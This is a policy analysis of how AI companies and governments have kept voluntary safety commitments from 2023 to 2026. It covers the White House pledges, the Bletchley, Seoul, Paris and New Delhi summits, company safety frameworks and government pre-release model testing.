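OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, or 25 of 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. IBM scored 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50 each, and Cohere 43. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, or four indicators, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

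The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 percent, while the other ten averaged 41 percent. The July 2023 signers averaged 69 percent and the September signers averaged 45 percent. The two months between signings are unlikely to explain that gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. The researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the July signers' businesses better.

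Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three indicators each. The text credits only Anthropic with an insider-threat programme. The results section also gives an average of 22.9 percent for weight security, apparently because of an error in Palantir's score. The September 2025 preprint's score table gives Palantir full marks, but the text of both versions lists it among the companies that scored zero. Counting Palantir as a zero produces the 17 percent average.

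Some of the scoring was generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, on an indicator that measures whether a company tests its models but not how well. But Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company had squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o, a flagship model, into one week. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the Post.

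The two assessments also disagree about OpenAI's bug bounty. Stein-Perlman said it did not meet the commitment because it excluded problems with the company's models. Wang and colleagues, using evidence from up to five months later, gave OpenAI both available points. The company may have changed its programme in between, or the assessors may have interpreted the commitment's loose wording differently.

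### Secrecy or inaction

The main objection to the study is that a company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose this gets the same score of zero as one that leaves them unprotected. The researchers acknowledge that only the sixth commitment required companies to publish their work, and that full openness about security would weaken it.

They reply that the companies made these promises in public and say they favor transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. They add that for each of the three indicators on weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, which suggests that the others could have disclosed something without helping anyone steal the weights.

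The second reply is a good reason to ask companies for more. But it does not turn silence into evidence that a company did nothing, and how much silence reveals depends on the commitment:

- Publishing was the whole point of the sixth commitment, so here a missing document is itself the breach. By the preprint's score table, only five of the 16 companies had reported safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The one excuse is scope, since a company that had released nothing stronger than its earlier models owed no report.
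- A secret bug bounty is useless, because nobody can claim a prize they have not heard of. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outside reports, and most of them probably had no suitable programme.
- Weight security is the one area where a careful company has a real reason to stay quiet. The 17 percent average is the study's most striking figure and among its weakest evidence of broken promises.

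Some companies may also have scored low because a commitment made little sense for them. Wang and colleagues note that some signers largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

The study is good evidence of how much compliance the companies could demonstrate and, for some commitments, of compliance itself. It does not show what effect the commitments had, and the researchers do not claim that it does. They scored each company once, at the end of 2024, and had no score from before July 2023 for comparison. They used an automated search for what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", so a company could earn points for work it finished months before it signed. They also scored no companies that never signed, of which Mistral and xAI would have been the obvious comparison.

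Adobe's score shows why the missing baseline matters. The company received the maximum score for marking the origin of its images, but it had co-founded the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group for that purpose, in 2019. The Frontier Model Forum is more likely to be a result of the commitments. Under the second commitment, companies agreed to set up or join such a body, and four of the signers founded the forum that same month, though they may have planned it before making the commitment.

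The study found that the White House created no way to monitor the commitments, and that some companies judged their own compliance instead. Meta said it had shared information on risks by publishing material about its models, but that material was already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic did better with a web page that matches each of its commitments to the steps it has taken, although the researchers don't treat the page as proof that those steps were enough.

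### Asking the companies directly

When companies don't say whether they have kept a pledge, one option is to ask them. In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 27 technology companies announced *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, another set of eight commitments. The signers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, promised to work on watermarks, detect and respond to deceptive election content, and be transparent with the public about it. A year later the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, reviewed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

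The companies had three chances to report. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, and 85 percent gave him some information. Fewer than half supplied an update for the accord's website that September. When the Brennan Center asked all 27 in December, 12 replied. Only six companies answered every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Companies evidently respond more readily to a senator, who has more power over them than a think tank does.

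The replies were also incomplete. Even those to Warner covered only 75 percent of the commitments on average. X told the senator that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no mechanism. Adobe was more forthcoming, saying that tools for detecting AI-generated content were not yet accurate enough and that it was focusing on records of origin instead. The Brennan Center rated Adobe as having partly met the commitment on detection. That seems fair, and Adobe's explanation is more useful to a reader than a vague claim of success.

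Unlike Wang, the Brennan Center marked commitments as not applicable where they did not fit a company, so Arm, which designs processors, neither gained nor lost from having no content to moderate. The Center also accepted what companies told it without checking, and used each company's best rating from the three rounds. Asking companies produced more information than searching did, but that information was no better verified. The accord gave outsiders no right to audit, and the Brennan Center recommended that signers of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits.

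### Bletchley Park: two texts in two days

The AI Safety Summit of November 2023 produced a declaration for governments and a separate statement about testing. Wang and colleagues count 29 governments that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The United States, China and the European Union were among them. Rappler describes the declaration as a common approach to identifying AI's risks and ways to mitigate them. It was the summit's main diplomatic success, though it required very little of the signatories.

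In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments affirm that developers of unusually powerful AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. They "encourage" everyone involved to be transparent, in ways that suit the context, about plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. The declaration did not require companies or governments to do anything. The summit also commissioned a report on the state of the science, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helped deliver.

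The testing statement came a day later from a smaller meeting. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, including the United States, Japan and Singapore but not China. It also lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Britain published it as a summary by the summit's chair, and no company signed it.

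The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. They acknowledged that governments should ensure that models are externally evaluated before and after release, and they expressed a "shared ambition" to put all this into practice. But they set no date, and no company committed to hand over a model. Governments' role was also narrower than most coverage implied. Governments were to ensure that frontier models "developed within their countries" were tested, working with other governments "as appropriate". Most of the listed companies are American, so under this wording the United States had the main responsibility for testing their models.

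Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, described the outcome in much stronger terms, calling it a landmark agreement under which governments and companies would test new models together before release. A UK government press release presented it as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

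Accounts differed on the number of companies. Computer Weekly later put it at four, while a report of Sunak's speech mentioned eight that would "deepen" the access they already gave British researchers. That access went back to June 2023, when, according to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, Sunak announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would let British researchers see new models early. The June promise was clearer than anything in the November statement, but it too reached the public in Sunak's words.

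### Did the companies break a promise?

In spring 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released models without first giving Britain's institute access. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had given it access before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, relayed the story in its newsletter and concluded that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

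Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful model then available to the public, without first giving Britain time to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. People at other companies worried that testing might leak their secrets or slow their releases.

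Readers of the newsletter soon asked which promise the companies had broken. One had found no good source for any commitment and suspected journalists had repeated a misunderstanding. Another thought the companies had probably agreed to something verbally and had broken the spirit of that agreement, but no written term. The best argument for the second view is that none of the companies quoted denied making a promise, as a company that had made none would be expected to do.

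On the published evidence, no company breached the November statement, because it did not require them to give access. It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept their June promise. Early access to new models is close to what they later failed to provide, but without their own wording it is impossible to know what exceptions they intended. Britain's government shares the blame because it announced an agreement on testing without publishing terms that anyone could hold the companies to.

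Access improved afterwards. The institute tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). It had no statutory powers, and officials said companies came forward because its work was "world leading". If so, Bletchley may have affected testing mainly through the institute that Britain launched there, because companies could benefit from its expertise.

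By September 2025 the roles had partly reversed. Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing bodies. Google DeepMind was the only company Politico had credited with giving access in spring 2024, but civil society groups were now complaining that its releases of new models fell short of its later public commitments.

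### Government testing in 2026

Testing before release is still voluntary in Britain, and the American government now has considerable influence over when it happens. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the United States had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and that it was doing this "because they're American companies". Meta had made much the same argument on its own behalf two years earlier.

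Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to a set of American organisations. It said it was working with the government to widen access. Anthropic had reason to be cautious, because the government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

The American tests are officially voluntary too. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a review window of up to 30 days before a frontier model's release, but it gave the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August. According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), it covers the hacking abilities of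 advanced American models. Companies had agreed to test for more than that in 2023.

Outsiders cannot judge whether companies are complying, because the White House has kept the framework secret. Sherri Wang (2026) of DIGITIMES noted that the White House announced the framework without releasing the document, the metrics or the start date. The text was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

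The American testing centre has also changed. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the White House's involvement has raised doubts about that independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The public may therefore not learn which tests the centre ran or who saw the results first, even if a company hands over every model on time.

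The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, has acknowledged that it lacks access to Mythos 5.1. But the governments at Bletchley Park made each country responsible for ensuring that its own companies' models were tested, and nothing they agreed entitles Britain to test an American model before release, let alone to test it first.

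## 2024: the Seoul commitments and who honoured them

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whereas the companies at Bletchley Park had produced no text of their own that they could be held to. Under the commitments, each company promised to set thresholds for severe risks, to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later. Twelve of the 20 published a framework, and only six of those frameworks include both thresholds and conditions for halting development and deployment.

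### What the text asks for

The UK government published the commitments as eight numbered paragraphs under three intended outcomes. Companies are to manage the risks of their frontier models (paragraphs I to V), be accountable for doing so (VI) and be transparent about it (VII and VIII).

| Paragraph | What a company promises | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks before deploying it | Whether to assess before and during training, and whether to consider outside evaluations ("as appropriate") |
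| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable | Where the thresholds lie, and whether to consult its government ("as appropriate") |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within them | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the worst case not develop or deploy the model | Whether the remaining risk is low enough ("if they assess"), and what counts as "the extreme" |
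| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much |
| VI | Follow I to V and assign people and resources | What is "sufficient" |
| VII | Be publicly transparent about I to VI | What is too risky or too commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks | Whether they take part ("how, if at all") |

Paragraph IV went further than anything in the 2023 White House text. Companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring its risks below their thresholds. Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed this promise in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but added that other regulation would have to accompany it.

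The weakness is that the company chooses the threshold, tests the model and judges whether its safeguards have brought the risk back down. A company that sets a high threshold or runs a lenient test may never reach the point where it has to stop.

Other parts of the text limit this freedom a little. Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk. According to a note on definitions, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A framework without a usable threshold therefore falls short of the text, even though the company could choose almost any threshold.

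Paragraph IV also makes no exception for a company whose rival has already released something equally dangerous. Companies may change their approach, but they must publish the changes and the reasons for them.

The preamble to the Seoul commitments repeats the eight White House commitments, in the same order, as "current best practices". This extended them to companies that had not made them in Washington, including Mistral, Naver, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The text sets only one deadline, for publishing a framework.

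As in 2023, the commitments are narrow, covering only models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. According to the press release, the companies would "each publish safety frameworks", even though a company behind the leaders might argue that it has no models that need one.

### Who published

Some signatories already had safety frameworks before the summit. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI had adopted one by the end of that year. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI's was still a draft.

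The timing of the safety frameworks is fairly good evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect. Most appeared in the months between the signing and the deadline, and Meta published its own just days before the deadline. Some of these companies might have written one anyway, since the leading developers already had. But they probably published sooner because there was a fixed date and anyone could check whether they had met it.

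The four late signatories were Magic, Nvidia and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. Magic and Nvidia published, and the other two did not. METR named six companies with nothing to show:

- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, from China
- Inflection AI, from the United States
- Mistral AI, from France
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates

Some counts list six companies without a framework and others list eight, because IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Signatories had committed to publish a framework "focused on severe risks", and neither document is one, so eight seems the fairer count.

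Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) also counted eight missing in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, first posted in November 2025. That was the same number as in March. The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers fewer companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks.

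| Date | Signatories counted | Published | Not published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 20 | 12 | 8, including IBM and Samsung | METR |
| November 2025 | 20 | 12 | 8 | Zhang and colleagues |
| June 2026 | 7 | 5 | 2 (Mistral and Zhipu) | Future of Life Institute |

Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had therefore still not published safety frameworks almost 16 months after the deadline. The index does not cover the other six signatories that had not published by the 2025 counts, so one of them may have done so since.

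The companies that have not published safety frameworks have offered little public explanation, though two of them were enthusiastic at the start. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection, said in the Seoul press release that the company looked forward to "discussing our safety framework" at the French summit. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, said it was imperative to put robust safety measures first. He later signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely, but Zhipu still has no published framework.

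Zhipu's reliance on the state is the closest thing to an explanation for its silence. The Future of Life Institute criticised it, along with Alibaba and DeepSeek, for deferring entirely to government guidance. Since August 2023, China has required providers of many public generative AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, those rules deal mainly with content and security, not catastrophic risks. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies also signed domestic safety commitments, which include testing before release. These measures don't replace a published framework, but they may explain why a Chinese company felt little pressure to write one for an international audience.

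Mistral has less of an excuse for not publishing a framework. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for a similar one, so it may have already written one for regulators. If so, it could keep its Seoul promise by publishing it. The institute's reviewers suggest another explanation for the missing framework, that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks it would address.

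### What the frameworks contain

Some companies published a framework but did not fully keep the rest of their commitments. A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), which tracked the commitments, reported that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully met them. Its examples were Mistral, Meta and xAI, two of which had published frameworks.

In METR's December 2025 comparison of the 12 documents, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six of the 20 signatories, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have all three. Amazon and xAI lack only conditions for halting development, and Magic lacks only conditions for halting deployment. Naver and Nvidia each have conditions for one kind of halt but no thresholds, and Cohere has none of the three.

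METR recorded only whether each element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8 percent.

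Measurable thresholds were rare. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less for stating thresholds in numbers, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI had one of the better examples, for AI that speeds up AI research. The company would reach this threshold if it could make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months, which someone with access to its records could check. No company scored above 10 percent for measurable targets for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

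The companies scored no better on whether they had a clear policy of halting when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI shared the top score of only 50 percent, and the other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. xAI's score seems generous, since it was given for a promise that the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, which commits it to very little.

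These scores should be read with some caution. The researchers deliberately chose an ambitious standard, and an industry only a few years old was bound to compare poorly with nuclear power. They also graded companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. SaferAI, where the research took place, helped write G42's framework, which came third. But the standard does not fully explain the low scores, because better terms were already available. A company that copied the best existing clause on each criterion from its rivals would score 54 percent, three times the median.

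The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts looked at later versions and graded them somewhat more generously. For safety frameworks it gave Anthropic B−, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C− and xAI D. It put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead because its written promises were more explicit. Zhipu received D− without having a framework, largely because of Chinese regulation, so the institute's grades do not measure only what companies have promised.

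Several frameworks also make their promises at least partly conditional on what competitors do, an exception that the Seoul text left out. Under the versions that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic and OpenAI could judge their safeguards partly by what rivals were doing. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had already created the same danger without equivalent protection, on the grounds that its own model would then add little risk. Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Google's February 2025 framework went further by describing some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which Google might not adopt unless others did.

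The Seoul promise was valuable because it had no such clause. A company can invoke one on its own judgement, and once one company has done so, the next has a better excuse to do the same. There is still a reasonable argument for these clauses, because if a rival has released an equally dangerous model, holding back another may prevent little harm, and the careful company loses customers.

Companies can also change a threshold after a model has reached it. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded specific thresholds in the company's draft framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. In August xAI published a final framework without those thresholds, so the hacking results could not breach it.

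Companies have kept changing their frameworks since. METR's *Published company policies* shows that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and that during the year it reached version 3.4 of its framework, up from the version 2.2 that Stelling and colleagues graded. By that summer, the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or abandoned such promises.

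### From a threshold to a response

For example, the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR compared in 2025 sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

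The process then runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI tests the model in ways meant to bring out its full abilities, and sends the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group.
2. The group assesses whether the model has reached a threshold.
3. At High, the company must have suitable security in place during development, and it cannot release the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. These can include resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring for misuse and limiting access to vetted users.
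4. At Critical, it needs sufficient safeguards even if it never plans to release the model, and must halt further development until it has them.
5. The group reviews the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI tests the High threshold with a harmless stand-in task. Five of 100 novices succeed with only the tools of 2021, and 15 of another 100 succeed when they also have the model. The model has tripled the success rate, but 85 percent of the people using it still fail. The framework has no numerical cutoff for "meaningful" help, so the group has to decide whether this result qualifies, and two honest reviewers could disagree.

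If the group decides that a model has crossed a threshold, the model needs stronger safeguards. The framework also does not settle whether those safeguards are good enough if testers break through them in, say, two of every 100 attempts. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group's participation, which the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to change. OpenAI has no written rule requiring it to tell anyone outside the company when a model crosses a threshold, so the public could learn of the decision only if OpenAI chose to disclose it.

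This process has a named threshold, a response and people responsible for each step, so it is much better than a promise to test rigorously. But an outsider can more easily check whether OpenAI followed the steps than whether it reached the right answer.

Even a vague threshold can prompt a willing company to act. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds. As a precaution, it strengthened the security of the model's weights and its defences against jailbreaks, as Zhang and colleagues recount. The Seoul commitments had little to do with this, since Anthropic's framework was older.

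### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most public argument about whether a company had broken the Seoul commitments concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and let anyone use it for free, but called the release "experimental" and published no safety report. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises made at both the White House and Seoul.

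*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, sets out the sequence. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card, a document describing a model and its tests, because the release was experimental. On 9 April the company said it had tested the model internally, but would not tell Fortune whether Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part. The model card it published on 16 April, 22 days after the release, did not mention outside testing. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. A longer report appeared in June.

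In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians accused the company on 29 August of a "troubling breach of trust". They relied mainly on paragraph VIII, which requires companies to explain the role of outsiders, including governments. They also cited the duty to assess risks "before deploying" and rejected the experimental label, arguing that Google had deployed the model "in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet could use it. They asked Google to adopt that definition, set a timetable for safety reports, and state for each model which outside bodies had tested it and when.

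A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). This answered a question about the institute's involvement that Fortune had asked more than four months earlier. According to TIME, however, Google had not given the institute access to the model before release. Google's statement can still be true, because the company did not say when the institute's checks took place.

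The wording favours Google on testing. Paragraph I requires a company to assess risks before deployment, which Google said it had done, and to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". It does not require the company to publish the results at the same time. PauseAI partly accepted this. It accused Google of breaking the spirit of paragraph I and explicitly breaking paragraph VIII.

The case against Google on paragraph VIII is stronger. The words "if at all" allow a company to answer that no government was involved, but not to refuse to answer. Google refused in April, and its later reports did not settle the matter. Its best defence is that the paragraph has no deadline and does not clearly require a separate explanation for each model. On that reading, Google complied late. The reading is fair, since the drafters set a date for only one duty, but it is a weak defence because Google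 knew the answer all along.

Other companies had similar or worse records than Google. Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it had promised in its own framework to share evaluation results. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. PauseAI UK had a practical reason to pick Google DeepMind, since it was the only frontier developer headquartered in Britain and parliamentarians there could expect a reply.

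## 2025 and early 2026: the Paris and New Delhi summits

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish safety frameworks by the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. By then governments were turning to other subjects. Their Paris statement was mainly about access to AI, sustainability and the public interest, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. A year later, in New Delhi, both countries endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "safety". Thirteen companies there also jointly promised to publish data on how people use their AI systems and to test those systems in more languages. Neither promise requires companies to address the severe risks that the Seoul commitments covered.

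### From safety to investment

Governments had concentrated on threats to humanity's survival at Bletchley Park. The Seoul summit added a network of safety institutes and the companies' pledges. Paris broadened the agenda to sustainability and access to infrastructure, and India, the first host from the Global South, focused its summit on using AI in farming, health care, education and government. Singh and colleagues describe the series as a move "from safety to action to impact".

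There was a reasonable case for the change, since most countries have no frontier developer and little influence over how one tests its models. A health ministry in such a country may have more use for evidence that a diagnostic tool works in its own clinics than for a threshold in an American company's safety framework. Singh and colleagues add that rules shaped only by the leading developers could entrench those developers' advantage. But an attack or accident involving a frontier model could also affect countries other than the one that built it, so countries without developers also have something to lose when summits drop safety from the agenda.

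The new agenda made agreement easier because it required fewer sacrifices. A company that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival that releases one, whereas building a data centre in India is something it expects to profit from even if its rivals promise nothing.

Fortune reported that Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. But the two biggest pledges announced in New Delhi, both from Indian conglomerates, run for much longer. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. Spread evenly, these would bring in only a little over $50 billion in the first two years. Some of the other money was not new. *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, notes that Microsoft's $50 billion for the Global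 South predated the summit and that Google was restating an earlier $15 billion plan.

In New Delhi, OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of Tata Consultancy Services' new data centre unit, and Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru and said that India had become its second-largest market. Some policymakers told Fortune that the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. They saw this as a continuation of the Paris summit, where commerce had begun to replace governance as the priority.

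### The Paris statement

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit. Its main text was a declaration, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). According to the text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories base their actions on three principles: science, solutions and policy standards. The solutions were to focus on open AI models, within each country's rules.

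Safety was one of many aims in the statement. The signatories wanted AI to be sustainable and, in the words Reuters quoted, "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), they also warned against market concentration and called for a global dialogue on how to govern AI. They acknowledged the voluntary commitments from earlier summits but set no new deadline for the companies that had not yet published a framework.

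The summit's most concrete results concerned energy. The International Energy Agency was to lead an observatory on AI's electricity use, and companies and others formed a coalition to make AI more sustainable. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* records that the agency's head, Fatih Birol, gave 10 April as the observatory's launch date. The summit produced no similarly specific, dated action on severe risks.

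Counts of signatories vary. The Brussels Times gave 58 countries, and Singh and colleagues gave 57 in one place and 58 in another, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action counted 61 countries and the same two organisations. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave a total of 64, including the Vatican. Some countries may have joined after the first lists came out, as they later did in New Delhi. China, France, India, Australia and Singapore all signed.

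### Why the United States and Britain refused

The American government did not immediately explain its refusal. The best evidence of its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He wanted governments to talk about the opportunities of AI, and he warned that heavy European regulation could hold back innovation. The statement's call for more global governance and its warning about market concentration fit poorly with that position, especially since American companies led the market.

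Britain's complaint was almost the opposite. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on AI's potential threat to national security. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest", but would keep working with France on other initiatives.

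The scope of the Paris text partly answers the national security objection. The signatories stated that it covered only civil uses of AI, and that this followed the approach of the earlier summits, one of which Britain had hosted and the other co-hosted. But civil uses can still raise security questions. A criminal could use an ordinary commercial model to plan a cyberattack, and Britain could fairly have wanted the text to include more on such risks.

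Britain's signature in New Delhi a year later makes its stated reasons for refusing in Paris less convincing. The New Delhi text is no clearer on global governance and has only a general sentence on national security, about understanding "potential security aspects", so Britain's objections to the Paris text should have applied to it too. Britain may have given more weight to its relations with India, or preferred not to stay outside a text that the United States had endorsed. It may also have liked the new emphasis on security, having renamed its own safety institute a security institute days after Paris.

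The American change of position is easier to explain. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged countries to build on American technology instead. The declaration his government endorsed refers to respecting national sovereignty and repeatedly describes its own initiatives as voluntary, so the United States could sign it without changing its policy.

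### A "missed opportunity"

Some of the sharpest criticism of Paris came from people who had supported the earlier summits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the meeting a "missed opportunity" in a statement on 11 February 2025. He wanted future summits to address how to keep democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and its economic effects. He also wanted governments to enforce transparency about safety frameworks, which would have turned part of the Seoul commitments into law.

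Amodei had a stake in the matter. Anthropic presents itself as the more careful developer, and a policy of keeping democracies ahead would benefit American companies, including his own. But Yoshua Bengio, who was not selling a model, also said that the summit had missed its chance to take the risks of frontier models seriously. He had chaired the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which came out in January 2025, shortly before the summit, so the leaders in Paris had a current review of the evidence.

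The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reported that civil society groups were similarly disappointed by the emphasis on promise and opportunity. It noted that the Seoul commitments still applied to their 20 signatories, but thought the future of the commitments was uncertain now that the summits had a different focus.

The critics were right about the statement, though work on safety did not stop. Several companies published their frameworks in the weeks before the Paris summit to meet the deadline set in Seoul. The leaders in Paris could have asked the remaining companies for their frameworks, or agreed on a new deadline for improving the weak ones. They did neither, so a company that had published nothing could attend without having to explain itself.

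### The New Delhi Declaration

The New Delhi Declaration appeared late on 21 February 2026, the day after the summit closed. It covers seven themes, each with one or two products of the working groups that prepared the summit. The table shows what the endorsers say about each product, based on the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

| Theme | Main product | What endorsers do |
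|---|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | A charter on spreading access to AI | "Take note" of it |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a library of successful uses of AI | "Take note" of it |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, tests and good practice | "Recognize" its development |
| Science | A network of research institutions | "Take note" of it |
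| Social empowerment | A platform for sharing knowledge | "Take note" of its development |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers, and a playbook | "Take note" of them |
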